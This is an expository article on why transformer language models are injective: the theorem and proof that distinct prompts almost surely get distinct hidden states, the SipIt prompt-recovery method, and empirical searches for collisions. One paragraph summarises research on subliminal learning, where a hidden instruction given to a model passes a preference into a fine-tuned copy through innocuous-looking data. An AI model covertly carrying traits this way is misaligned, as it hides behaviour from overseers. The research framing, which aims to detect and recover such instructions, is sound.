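# Injectivity of transformer language models and exact recovery of prompts from hidden states

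## What it means for a language model to be injective

A language model is injective if two different inputs never produce the same internal state. The internal state then determines the input completely, including wording and punctuation, so anyone who has the state could in principle recover the text. Many researchers had assumed that language models are not injective, because most of their components can map different inputs to the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argued in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the whole model is nevertheless injective for practically every setting of its parameters. Their preprint appeared in October 2025, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper in 2026.

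### Prompts and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The open model Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens. Every model has a context length K, the largest number of tokens it accepts, so the set of possible prompts is finite. The set is still enormous, since Mistral's vocabulary allows about a billion prompts of just two tokens.

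Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model begins by looking up a vector of d numbers for each token, the token's embedding. In the version that Nikolaou and colleagues analyse, it then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The width d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. From there on the model keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, and a stack of layers adds to it. Each layer consists of an attention step and a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Both take a normalized copy of the stream as input and add their output to the stream itself. If X is the matrix with one row per token, a layer computes

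H = X + attention(norm(X)), and then X′ = H + MLP(norm(H)).

The MLP processes each row separately, so only attention moves information between positions. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the rows, with all weights positive. In a decoder-only model, attention is causal, meaning the average includes only the position itself and earlier ones.

A hidden state is the vector of d numbers that the model holds at one position after one layer. Because attention is causal, the hidden state at the third token depends only on the first three tokens. Only the state at the final position, called the last-token state, depends on the whole prompt. To predict the next token, the model normalizes the last-token state of the final layer and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary item. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

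The per-position states are the hidden states at all positions of one layer, and they form a matrix with one row per token. For a 1,000-token prompt in Llama-3-8B, this matrix holds about 4.1 million numbers, while the last-token state holds 4,096. Injectivity of the last-token state is the stronger claim. The later layers compute the final last-token state from the matrix, so if that state identifies the prompt, the matrix must too. The reverse does not follow, because two different matrices could lead to the same final last-token state.

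### Injective, surjective, invertible

A function is injective if it maps different inputs to different outputs. It is surjective if every element of the target set is the output of some input. A function with both properties is bijective and has an inverse defined on the whole target set. A country's passport numbering is injective but not surjective. No two of its passports share a number, so each issued number identifies one passport, but many possible numbers belong to no passport.

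There are finitely many prompts and infinitely many vectors of d numbers, so almost every vector is the hidden state of no prompt. "Invertible" in the paper's title therefore has to mean that an inverse exists on the set of states that prompts produce. If someone averages the states of two prompts, or adds noise to one, the result will generally lie outside that set, and no prompt will correspond to it exactly. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing typical language models as not invertible in the strict, bijective sense but invertible when the inputs are restricted to those the model actually receives.

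An injective model can have an inverse without there being a practical way to compute it. A table listing every prompt with its state would invert the model, but nobody could build one. Nikolaou and colleagues provide a practical algorithm, SipIt, which recovers the prompt from the per-position states.

### Three different functions

The title *Language models are injective and hence invertible* confused many people. According to a blog post of the same name, thousands of X users posted ChatGPT screenshots as supposed disproofs. The post attributes the confusion to readers thinking of a function from vectors to vectors, or from text to text, while the theorem concerns the function from a prompt to the model's activations.

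A single layer is a function from vectors to vectors. Its domain contains every matrix of real numbers, including the vast majority that no prompt produces. The usual components are not injective on this domain, but they can be surjective. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many standard building blocks, including networks that normalize before each layer, are almost always surjective. This does not conflict with the finiteness argument above, because the proof lets the input range over a continuum of vectors.

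The function from a prompt to generated text is plainly many-to-one. Take the prompts "Is seven a prime number? Answer yes or no." and "Is Paris in France? Answer yes or no." A competent model answers "yes" to both. That is no counterexample, because the merging happens after the hidden state. The model turns each last-token state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program that runs the model then keeps one token and drops the rest. One prompt might give "yes" a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.91, and the printed answer would be the same. (If the program draws the token at random, as many chat services do, the text is not even a function of the prompt, since one prompt can yield several answers.)

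Nikolaou and colleagues tested this case on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini-instruct. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and appended the same unfinished sentence about the quick brown fox to each, so that the next token was always "dog". They counted two different prompts as colliding, or having the same hidden state, if their states were within one millionth of each other. In the final layer, the smallest distance between any two last-token states was 3.5 for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama and 18.9 for Phi. Because all these prompts end in identical tokens, the differences between their last-token states must have come from earlier tokens through attention. After the first layer the states were still close together, with a smallest distance of 0.012 in Mistral. The researchers also tested translation and addition exercises that differed only in the separator between question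 and answer, such as an arrow or a colon. They found no collisions among roughly 140,000 pairs with equal answers.

### Why transformers looked lossy

The older belief rested on correct observations about the components. LayerNorm, the normalization step in GPT-2 and many other models, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned constants. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have the same deviations from their means, so LayerNorm maps both to the same output. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the subtraction as removing a vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and calls the loss irreversible. The learned constants cannot restore what was removed, because they are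 the same for all vectors, while each vector has its own mean and standard deviation.

Gupta and colleagues also ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that the hidden vectors had, on average, no component along that direction, so LayerNorm removes little in practice. Still, a small loss is enough to make a function many-to-one, and LayerNorm acts again just before the model computes its predictions. Two last-token states that differ by the same constant in every entry therefore give exactly the same next-token probabilities, so equal predictions don't prove that two states are equal.

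The MLP applies an activation function to each number separately, and this function can give the same output for different inputs. A common one, SiLU, is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). As x decreases from zero, SiLU falls below zero and then rises back towards it, so −1 and about −1.60 both give −0.27. Attention takes averages, and different values can have the same average. With equal weights, 2 and 4 give the same result as 3 and 3. Nikolaou and colleagues mention two more reasons to suspect that transformers are not injective. The output that a layer adds to the residual stream can cancel what was there, and in stacks made only of attention, the rows of the matrix become similar extremely fast with depth.

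One component has a worse reputation than it deserves. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and only rescales; the Llama models use it. In the idealized form that *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) analyses, RMSNorm projects every vector onto a sphere, so x and 2x have the same image and the length is lost. Practical implementations, however, always include a small positive constant ε in the denominator, as *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) points out. Leaving aside the learned scale factors, which do no harm as long as none of them is zero, the formula is

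RMSNorm(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

With a positive ε, the function is one-to-one. The output points in the same direction as the input, and its length is ρ / √(ρ²/d + ε), where ρ is the length of the input. This length strictly increases with ρ, so the output's direction and length determine the input. By the same argument, LayerNorm with a positive ε loses only the input's mean.

All of this holds in exact arithmetic. Suppose ε is 0.00001 and two vectors point in the same direction, with root mean squares of 1 and 2. After RMSNorm, their root mean squares are 0.999995 and 0.99999875, and coarse rounding would erase the difference. Rounding can also produce collisions in whole models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Nikolaou and colleagues, reports a modest number of collisions when activations had only 4 bits and none at full precision.

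### Many-to-one functions on a finite set

A function can be many-to-one on its full domain and still give every point of a particular finite set a different value. Consider f(x, y) = x + wy, which maps a point in the plane to a single number, with w a fixed weight. For any w, f is not injective on the plane, because it maps a whole line of points to each value. On the four corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its values are 0, 1, w and 1 + w. With w = 0.3 these are 0, 1, 0.3 and 1.3, all different, so each value identifies its corner. Two corners share a value only if w is exactly −1, 0 or 1, and a w drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of those three numbers.

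Similarly, the first layer of a transformer can receive only the finitely many matrices formed by the embeddings of actual prompts, and each later layer receives only what the previous layer produced from them. LayerNorm maps two vectors to the same output only if they differ by exactly the same constant in all d entries. With d = 4,096, this requires 4,095 equations to hold at once. Even then, the unnormalized vectors remain in the residual stream, and the layer adds its output to them, so identical normalized vectors do not by themselves make the states equal.

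The analogy leaves one serious doubt, because the weights of a trained model are not drawn at random. Training moves them towards values that predict text well, and it might conceivably move them onto an exceptional value, the counterpart of w = 1. Transformers do have exceptional values. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes no hidden state.

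The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds both at random initialization and after training. It covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a finite context length K and at least one attention head per layer. Every component must be real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own power series; exponentials, SiLU and LayerNorm with a positive ε all qualify. The initial parameters can come from any distribution that has a density, such as a Gaussian, and training can run for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state that the prompt s produces under the resulting parameters θ. Then, with probability one over the initial draw, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every two different prompts s and s′ of at most K tokens. The theorem gives no positive minimum for the distance between the two states.

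## Why distinct prompts almost surely get distinct hidden states

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues holds the prompts fixed and varies the parameters. Take two different prompts, s and s′. Every setting θ of the parameters gives them two last-token states, and the squared distance between these states is a single number:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts have the same hidden state exactly when h(θ) = 0. The proof shows that the parameter settings where this happens have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all settings, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. If the initial parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, they fall in this set with probability zero. A separate argument shows that gradient descent doesn't move them into this set later.

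### Two prompts in a toy model

Consider the prompts abb and bab, and write e(a) and e(b) for the embeddings of the two tokens. Let the model be a single attention head. Its output at the last position is a weighted sum of the three embeddings, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that depend only on position and add up to 1. The last-token states are then

- for abb: w₁e(a) + w₂e(b) + w₃e(b)
- for bab: w₁e(b) + w₂e(a) + w₃e(b)

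Both prompts end in b, so the third terms cancel, and the difference between the states is

(w₁ − w₂)(e(a) − e(b)).

With e(a) = (1, 0), e(b) = (0, 1) and weights w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.3 and w₃ = 0.2, the state of abb is (0.5, 0.5) and the state of bab is (0.3, 0.7). The squared distance h between them is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. In general, h is (w₁ − w₂)² times the squared distance between the embeddings, so it is zero only if w₁ = w₂ or e(a) = e(b).

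In the plane of possible values for w₁ and w₂, the collisions with w₁ = w₂ form a diagonal line. Suppose both weights come independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 0.5. The probability that they differ by less than 0.01 is about 4%, and by less than 0.001 about 0.4%. The probability that they are exactly equal is zero. Equal embeddings form an even thinner set, because all coordinates have to match.

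If all three weights are instead fixed at 1/3, the last-token state is the average of the embeddings, which is the same for abb and bab whatever the embeddings are. Then h is zero for every setting of the parameters, so random initialization cannot separate the two prompts. A real one-layer transformer without positional embeddings also gives both prompts the same last-token state. At the last position, a token's attention weight depends on which token it is and not on its position, so the head adds up the same three terms for both prompts. A proof of injectivity therefore has to show that the architecture does not force any pair of distinct prompts to collide.

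### Zero everywhere or almost nowhere

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so for each pair of distinct prompts it is enough to find one parameter setting that gives them different hidden states.

A real-analytic function f of one variable has only isolated zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Suppose f is zero at x₀, and expand it as a power series around that point. If some coefficient is not zero, let (x − x₀)ᵏ be the lowest power that has one. Close to x₀, this term outweighs all the higher powers together, so f has no other zero nearby. If all the coefficients are zero, f is zero on an interval around x₀, and the same reasoning at the edge of the interval extends the zeros until they cover the entire line. With several variables, the zeros can form curves and surfaces, but they still have no volume unless the function is zero everywhere.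 Nikolaou and colleagues rely on a 2015 proof by Boris Mityagin for the general statement.

The theorem's conclusion can fail for functions that are not analytic, such as ReLU, defined as max(0, x). ReLU is zero for all negative x and positive for all positive x, so a number drawn from a Gaussian centered at zero lands among its zeros half the time. The theorem does not apply to ReLU because the function has a kink at x = 0 and therefore no power series there.

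Nikolaou and colleagues check the components of the transformer one at a time. Embedding lookup selects rows from a table of parameters, which is a linear operation. Matrix products are polynomials in their entries. The softmax inside attention divides exponentials by their sum, which is always positive. Programmers usually implement the causal mask by adding minus infinity to the scores of later positions, but multiplying the exponentials of those positions by 0 before the division is equivalent and avoids the infinity. The sum stays positive because every position attends at least to itself. LayerNorm divides by the square root of the variance plus ε, which is never zero when ε is positive.

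Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Each last-token state is therefore a real-analytic function of the parameters, and so is h. We use the squared distance in h because the plain distance has a kink where it reaches zero.

### One separating setting for each pair

The remaining step is to find, for each pair of prompts, one parameter setting with h(θ) > 0. This setting doesn't have to produce a useful language model. Nikolaou and colleagues consider two cases.

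**The prompts differ in length or in their last token.** If all attention and MLP weights are zero, the layers add nothing to the residual stream, so the last-token state is the last token's embedding plus the vector for its position. If the last tokens differ, we can make the two states different by giving those tokens different embeddings and setting the position vectors to zero. If the lengths differ, as with ab and abb, we can make the states different by setting the embeddings to zero and giving positions 2 and 3 different vectors.

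If two distinct prompts have the same length and the same last token, they must differ at an earlier position, and attention has to carry that difference to the last one. The construction keeps one head in the first layer and switches off everything else. It uses three orthogonal unit vectors v, p and q, each with entries that sum to zero. LayerNorm only rescales combinations of these vectors because their mean is already zero. Three such vectors exist only if the width d is at least 4, which is true of every practical model.

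Let i be the first position where the prompts s and s′ differ. Position i has the position vector p, and the last position has q. The last token and the token at position i in s both have the embedding v. All other embeddings and position vectors are zero. The head's keys pick out p, so the last position gives nearly all its attention weight to position i. The head's values pick out v. The token at position i has this embedding in s but not in s′, so the head's output is large for s and close to zero for s′.

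For the prompts abb and bab, the recipe as printed works only when s is bab. In that case, b gets the embedding v and a gets the zero vector, which separates the prompts. If s is abb, b gets v as the last token and a gets v as the token at position 1, so the two tokens have the same embedding and the prompts get the same hidden state. The recipe fails whenever the token of s′ at position i is also the last token, and swapping the two prompts always fixes this.

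In this example, s = bab, d = 4, ε is negligible, and the keys are scaled so that position 1 gets 90% of the attention weight for bab. LayerNorm gives every non-zero row length 2. The v-component is then 1.41 in a row that holds v and a position vector, and 2 in a row that holds only v. The table shows the attention weight times the v-component at each position.

| Prompt | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Head output |
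|---|---|---|---|---|
| bab | 0.90 × 1.41 | 0.05 × 0 | 0.05 × 1.41 | 1.34 |
| abb | 0.97 × 0 | 0.016 × 2 | 0.016 × 1.41 | 0.06 |

The head writes its output into one coordinate of the residual stream, and the later layers pass it on unchanged. The last-token states differ by about 1.29 in that coordinate and agree in all others, so h is about 1.7. One positive value of h is enough to show that abb and bab collide only on a set of parameters of measure zero.

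### From one pair to all prompts

The two-token prompts of Mistral-7B form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. For each pair, the parameter settings that make the two prompts collide have probability zero. The probability that at least one pair collides is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is also zero. The same holds for all prompts up to the context length K, because they also form a finite number of pairs.

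The proof uses a different parameter setting for each pair of prompts. It shows that almost every setting separates all prompts, but it does not identify a specific one that does.

Some parameter settings do make distinct prompts collide, although the set of them has measure zero. The simplest sets every parameter to zero, which gives every prompt the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues describe less drastic ones. An engineer could give two tokens the same embedding, or could make two position vectors equal and tune the remaining weights to suppress other signals about order. In the second case, prompts that differ only in the order of the tokens at those two positions can collide, as abb and bab do in the toy model with w₁ = w₂. The tuning is necessary because causal attention also reveals order by letting position 2 receive information from position 1 but not the reverse.

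### Why training does not create collisions

Gradient descent changes the parameters step by step so as to reduce a loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. One step with step size η is the map

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the gradient. The initial parameters are random, and φ moves each possible starting point somewhere else. The danger is that φ might squeeze a region with positive volume into a set without volume, because that set could consist of collisions.

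For some combinations of loss and step size, a gradient step can collapse a continuous distribution of parameters to a single point. Suppose the model has one parameter θ and the loss is aθ²/2, with a positive constant a. The gradient is aθ, so a step of size η takes θ to (1 − ηa)θ. If η = 1/a, every starting point moves to 0 in one step, and a Gaussian distribution collapses to a point. If the model had a collision at θ = 0, training would produce it with certainty. For a = 2, this happens at a step size of 0.5, which is within the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem allows. The condition on the step size therefore cannot rule out a collapse without some knowledge of the loss.

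A slightly different step size is harmless. With a = 2 and η = 0.45, each step multiplies θ by 0.1, so the distribution becomes ten times narrower but keeps a density. After T steps it is 10ᵀ times narrower, and it shrinks to a point only in the limit of infinitely many steps. The theorem therefore covers any finite number of steps but not the point to which training would converge.

For many parameters, the factor by which φ changes small volumes is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant

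det(I − ηH(θ)),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the one-parameter example this is 1 − ηa, which is zero for all θ if η = 1/a. For a transformer with the usual cross-entropy loss, the determinant is a real-analytic function of θ. It is therefore zero everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, and again one example decides.

Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with all parameters at zero. The model computes its vocabulary scores as U(γ ⊙ n + β), where U is the output matrix, n is the normalized last-token state before the learned scale γ and shift β are applied, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. U, γ, n and β are all zero at this setting, so a small change in the parameters changes the scores, to second order, by the change in U times the change in β. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores there is w, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus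 the target distribution.

As a result H has the eigenvalues ‖w‖ and −‖w‖, each d times, and otherwise zeros. (The function cxy of two variables similarly has the eigenvalues c and −c.) The determinant is

(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ.

If the target is a single token from a vocabulary of m tokens, ‖w‖² equals 1 − 1/m, and other targets give smaller values. So ‖w‖ is below 1, and the determinant is positive for any step size η between 0 and 1. At this setting, the determinant is also nonzero for every larger step size except η = 1/‖w‖, which is just above 1 for a single target token.

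The published derivation relies on a general lemma about products that is false as stated, because it omits mixed second derivatives, which are nonzero even for the function xy. The omitted terms are zero at the all-zero setting, so the determinant is still correct. All prompts have the same hidden state at this setting, but that doesn't affect the argument, which uses the setting only to show that the determinant is not zero everywhere.

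By the inverse function theorem, φ is reversible in a small neighborhood of any point where the determinant is not zero, so it cannot map a set of positive measure there to a set of measure zero. Countably many such neighborhoods cover all settings except those with a zero determinant, which form a set of measure zero. So the starting points from which one step leads into a given set of measure zero also have measure zero. Applying this to the set of collisions, then to the starting points that lead there, and so on for T steps, shows that the initial parameters from which training ends in a collision have measure zero. The random draw therefore avoids them with probability one.

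The argument doesn't require φ to be one-to-one. Two initial settings may lead to the same trained model, and training may move almost all initial settings towards a small region of good models. The distribution of the trained parameters can be extremely concentrated as long as it still has a density.

**Mini-batches.** In practice, developers compute each gradient on a small batch of examples. The batch loss is the average over its examples, so at the all-zero setting the vector w is an average of vectors with length less than 1. Its length is therefore also less than 1, and the determinant stays positive. Nikolaou and colleagues allow batches chosen at random or by an adversary. A finite data set permits only finitely many sequences of T batches, and each sequence rules out only a measure-zero set of initial settings. Even an adversary who picks each batch after inspecting the current parameters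 can therefore force a collision only from initial settings that have probability zero.

The theorem assumes that the parameters have a joint density at initialization. Developers commonly start biases at exactly 0 and normalization scale factors at exactly 1, so the usual initial distribution has no such density. The result still holds at initialization, because both separating constructions work with these fixed values, so h is not identically zero as a function of the remaining, random parameters. However, the argument about volume does not apply to trained models, because it requires the initial distribution to have a density over all parameters.

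A different argument covers almost every learning rate. With the batches and schedule fixed, the squared distance between the two states after T steps is a real-analytic function of the random initial parameters and the overall learning rate c together. At c = 0 training changes nothing, so this function equals h at initialization, which is not identically zero. The zeros of the distance function therefore have measure zero in the combined space, so for almost every c, the two prompts collide after training with probability zero. This is consistent with the one-parameter example, where η = 1/a was the only exception.

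### Every position, every layer and the output

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proved a related result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it shows that if two prompts differ at some position, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely gives them different states at that position. This does not settle whether the last-token states differ. In the toy model with equal weights, for example, abb and bab have different states at position 1, e(a) and e(b), but identical states at position 3. The earlier result also does not extend to trained models.

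Mikael von Strauss's *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (November 2025) extends the theory from the final layer to every layer. For each layer and any fixed set of prompts up to the context length, either some pair of prompts has the same last-token state at that layer for every parameter setting, as in the model with equal weights, or the settings with a collision have measure zero. The theorem doesn't determine which case holds, but the separating constructions of Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first, because a transformer cut off after any of its layers is still a transformer of the kind they analyse. Since the number of layers is finite, almost every setting is injective at all layers at once.

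In the second case, the settings without collisions also form an open set. If a model has no collisions, all models with sufficiently similar parameters have none either. This holds because the number of prompts is finite, so there is a smallest distance between their distinct states, and a small enough change in the parameters cannot close it. With infinitely many prompts, the distances could become arbitrarily small without ever being zero. The probability argument, however, would still hold for a countably infinite list of prompts, since a countable sum of zeros is zero.

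For training, von Strauss replaces gradient descent with a more general condition on each update. The parameter settings that an update sends into any set of measure zero must themselves have measure zero. The update may depend on random choices such as the batch or added noise. Under this condition, the model is almost surely injective at all layers through any fixed number of training steps. The condition can fail if the optimizer clips weights or gradients, projects the parameters onto a fixed set or works in low precision.

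Developers train most large language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, so it matters whether Adam satisfies the condition. These optimizers adjust each step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Von Strauss treats the averages as additional coordinates alongside the parameters and asserts that the joint update typically has a non-zero Jacobian determinant almost everywhere, but he gives no proof for Adam specifically. Adam also normally starts with all averages at exactly zero, so the initial joint distribution of parameters and averages has no density to preserve. The argument with a variable learning rate does not carry over directly either, because Adam divides by the square root of an average that can be zero, where the square root is not analytic. The rigorous result covers gradient descent with or without mini-batches, but for Adam it remains plausible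 and unproved.

Von Strauss also considers symmetries. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters but not the function that the model computes. Either both versions have a collision or neither does, so injectivity depends only on the function.

The same method shows that distinct prompts almost surely get distinct next-token probabilities, even though different last-token states can give the same probabilities. The squared distance between two probability vectors is also a real-analytic function of the parameters, so for each pair of prompts it is again enough to find one parameter setting where the probabilities differ. The settings constructed above work with a suitable output matrix U. Their two last-token states do not differ by the same constant in every entry, so they remain different after LayerNorm with a positive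 ε. The probabilities then differ if one row of U gives its vocabulary item different scores for the two prompts and all other rows are zero.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use this extension to study whether data generated by a model with a hidden instruction identify that instruction. For example, a model instructed to love cats generates sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on these sequences can give the copy a preference for cats, although the data contain no reference to cats. For a candidate instruction, the expected loss on such data is a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions under the true instruction and under the candidate. This divergence is zero only if the distributions are equal. Since different prompts almost surely have different output distributions,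 only the true instruction minimizes the expected loss.

The result assumes unlimited, unfiltered samples and a perfect search over all possible instructions. With 10,000 samples per data set, the best search method that Hu and colleagues tried did not reach the minimum. Its instructions had an average loss of 0.437 across data sets for four animals, compared with 0.410 for the true instruction and 0.523 for no instruction. Even so, 18 of the 20 recovered instructions named the right animal.

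### The objection that the theorem is cheap

Almost-sure injectivity on a finite set of prompts is easy to achieve, even with a single real number per prompt. Suppose we assign a random real weight to every combination of position and token, and represent each prompt by the sum of the weights for the combinations it contains. Two different prompts get the same sum only if the weights satisfy a particular equation, which has probability zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, all the sums almost surely differ.

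This procedure uses no attention or training, and it needs one dimension instead of 4,096. If something this simple is injective, a proof that transformers are injective hardly shows that they are especially good at preserving information. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* similarly notes that a continuous space has more than enough points to give each prompt in a finite set its own.

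Injectivity does require little, as the objection says, but the proof is still necessary. Unlike a random projection, a transformer uses the same weights at every position and mixes the positions by averaging. The model with equal weights shows that a natural design of this type can merge prompts for every choice of parameters. The proof rules this out for a standard transformer, including for prompts that differ only in their first token and agree in the thousands that follow. It also had to cover training, which has no counterpart in a random projection and might have favored collisions. The theorem refutes the belief that normalization, averaging and many-to-one activation functions make collisions unavoidable.

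The theorem gives much less information about any particular model, because the probability refers to the random initial draw and a released model such as Llama-3.1-8B comes from one draw. To the extent that its training met the assumptions, a collision in that model has probability zero, but the theorem provides no way to verify that the model has none.

The proof also does not give a minimum distance between the states of different prompts, and under the random projection this distance can be tiny. Suppose the projection places Mistral's billion two-token prompts between 0 and 1, scattered roughly like independent random points. The smallest gap between N such points is typically about 1/N², or about 10⁻¹⁸ here. Ordinary 64-bit numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computer would store some different prompts as the same number, even though the projection is injective in exact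 arithmetic. A transformer's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room between them, but the proof does not guarantee that they are far apart.

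## Searching trained models for two prompts with the same state

The theorem cannot rule out collisions in a particular released model, so researchers have run many prompts through trained models and looked for pairs with the same last-token state. They also measure how far apart the states are.

### Five billion pairs of ordinary text

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from a mixture of English Wikipedia, C4 (web text), The Pile (a mixed corpus) and Python code from GitHub. They computed the last-token state of each prompt and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs of states. No two states coincided in any layer of any model. The table gives the distance between the two closest states.

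| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest value in the table is about a thousand times the collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. An appendix uses a different criterion, PyTorch's `allclose` function, and no pair met that either. The function treats two vectors as equal if each pair of entries agrees to within 10⁻⁸ plus a hundred-thousandth of the entry's size. This can be much more lenient than the fixed threshold, since two states of norm 100 could meet it at a distance of up to about 0.001.

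A second table in the same paper gives different final-layer minima at full precision: 1.274 instead of 0.620 for Llama, and 1.136 instead of 1.274 for Mistral. The two tables may use different samples, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. These differences, of up to about a factor of two, don't affect whether there are collisions, but they are a reason not to treat the minima as precise properties of the models.

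The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were almost identical pieces of Python code, and most pairs differed only in newline tokens at the end. In one Llama pair, both prompts contain the same configuration file up to the characters "#html", and one continues with several newlines. Their final states are 1.274 apart. In a similar Mistral pair, with a single extra newline, the final states are 1.146 apart. The researchers found no pair of dissimilar texts that came comparably close. The minimum distance therefore depends heavily on how many near-duplicates the sample contains.

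Prompts with the same continuation evidently do not have the closest states. In the quick-brown-fox test, the smallest final-layer distance in Llama was ten times the minimum in this general sample, partly because the test compared fewer pairs, about 50 million.

### Trends with depth and length

In all four models in the table, the smallest distance grows from the first layer to the last. Nikolaou and colleagues report the same trend for three sizes of GPT-2 and for Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. In Gemma 3, the distances also grow with model size.

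A smaller experiment gives exact values for every layer of GPT-2 Small. The researchers took 100 prompts, made 1,000 versions of each by adding a different single token, and recorded the smallest distance between any two of the 1,000 resulting states. Averaged over the prompts, this distance was 1.85 after the first layer, 2.50 after the sixth and 4.64 after the twelfth.

They also compared these distances with anisotropy, which measures how strongly a cloud of states is stretched along one direction. Layers with higher anisotropy tended to have larger minimum distances, with a correlation of 0.72. This correlation depends largely on the final layer, where anisotropy jumps from 0.09 to 0.29. Over the other eleven layers, the published values have a correlation of only about 0.43.

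Nikolaou and colleagues plot the smallest, average and largest distances against prompt length in GPT-2 Small, for prompts of up to about 500 tokens. All three rise quickly at short lengths and then level off, and Gemma 3 1B behaves similarly. Unrelated long texts evidently do not converge, even though attention averages over more tokens as a prompt grows. The plots do not show how the effect of changing one token varies as more text follows it.

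### Every continuation of ten prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues then tested prompts that differ only in the last token. They took the 10 prompts with the smallest last-token distances in their sample, appended each token of the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and compared the resulting states. In both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, all distances stayed well above the threshold.

The published size of this test, more than 343 billion pairs per model, is correct only for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which form 262,144 × 262,143 / 2 ≈ 34.36 billion pairs, and ten times this is 343.6 billion. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the same procedure gives about 12.6 billion pairs.

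The count also implies that the researchers compared each prompt's continuations only with one another. Comparing all 2.6 million continuations in Gemma would have required about 3.4 trillion pairs. This matters because the ten prompts apparently form five pairs with very similar states. The test compares different tokens appended to the same prompt, but not the same token appended to both prompts in a pair.

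A near-collision is more likely between sx and tx than between sx and sy. Because sx and tx end in the same token and have almost the same history, attention has to carry the entire difference to the last position. The last tokens of sx and sy differ, and their embeddings enter the residual stream directly at the position where the test measures the distance. The missing comparisons between sx and tx, for all five pairs and every token x, would number only about 1.3 million.

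The test provides good evidence that, after each of these ten prompts, every possible next token leads to a different state. SipIt depends on this property because it recovers each token using the ones before it, which it already knows. The test also shows that larger exhaustive searches are possible. On Gemma, it covered ten times as many pairs as an exhaustive search of single-token prompts would. The researchers call even that smaller search impractical because Gemma's vocabulary gives 34 billion pairs.

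### Margin and distance per changed token

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss measured two quantities in models of the LLaMA-3 family with 1 to 8 billion parameters and of the Qwen family with 0.5 to 3 billion. Write F(s) for the last-token state of the prompt s at a given layer. The margin is the smallest distance between the states of two different prompts in a set:

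margin = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖.

The co-Lipschitz constant takes into account how much the prompts differ. For two prompts of equal length, let H(s, s′) be the number of positions at which their tokens differ, known as the Hamming distance. Then

co-Lipschitz constant = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / H(s, s′).

If two prompts differ in four tokens and their states are 2 apart, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. A small constant means that the states of some pair of prompts are close together relative to the number of tokens in which the prompts differ.

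The prompts came from 100,000 film reviews and web texts, cut to a fixed number of tokens. Von Strauss estimated the margin as the first percentile of the distances from each state to its nearest neighbor, so for 99% of the prompts the nearest neighbor is at least that far away. This makes the estimate less sensitive to outliers, but it ignores the 1% of prompts with the closest neighbors, which would include any near-collisions. A separate check found no bit-for-bit identical states in any layer.

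The raw margin grows with depth, as in the measurements by Nikolaou and colleagues, but so does the average length of the states. The margin divided by this average length stays roughly the same from layer to layer. The states tend to get longer because every layer adds to the residual stream and none rescales it. The layers can work equally well with long states because they read only a normalized copy. If two states of length 10 are 2 apart and both grow to length 100 without changing direction, they end up 20 apart, but the normalized distance is still 0.2.

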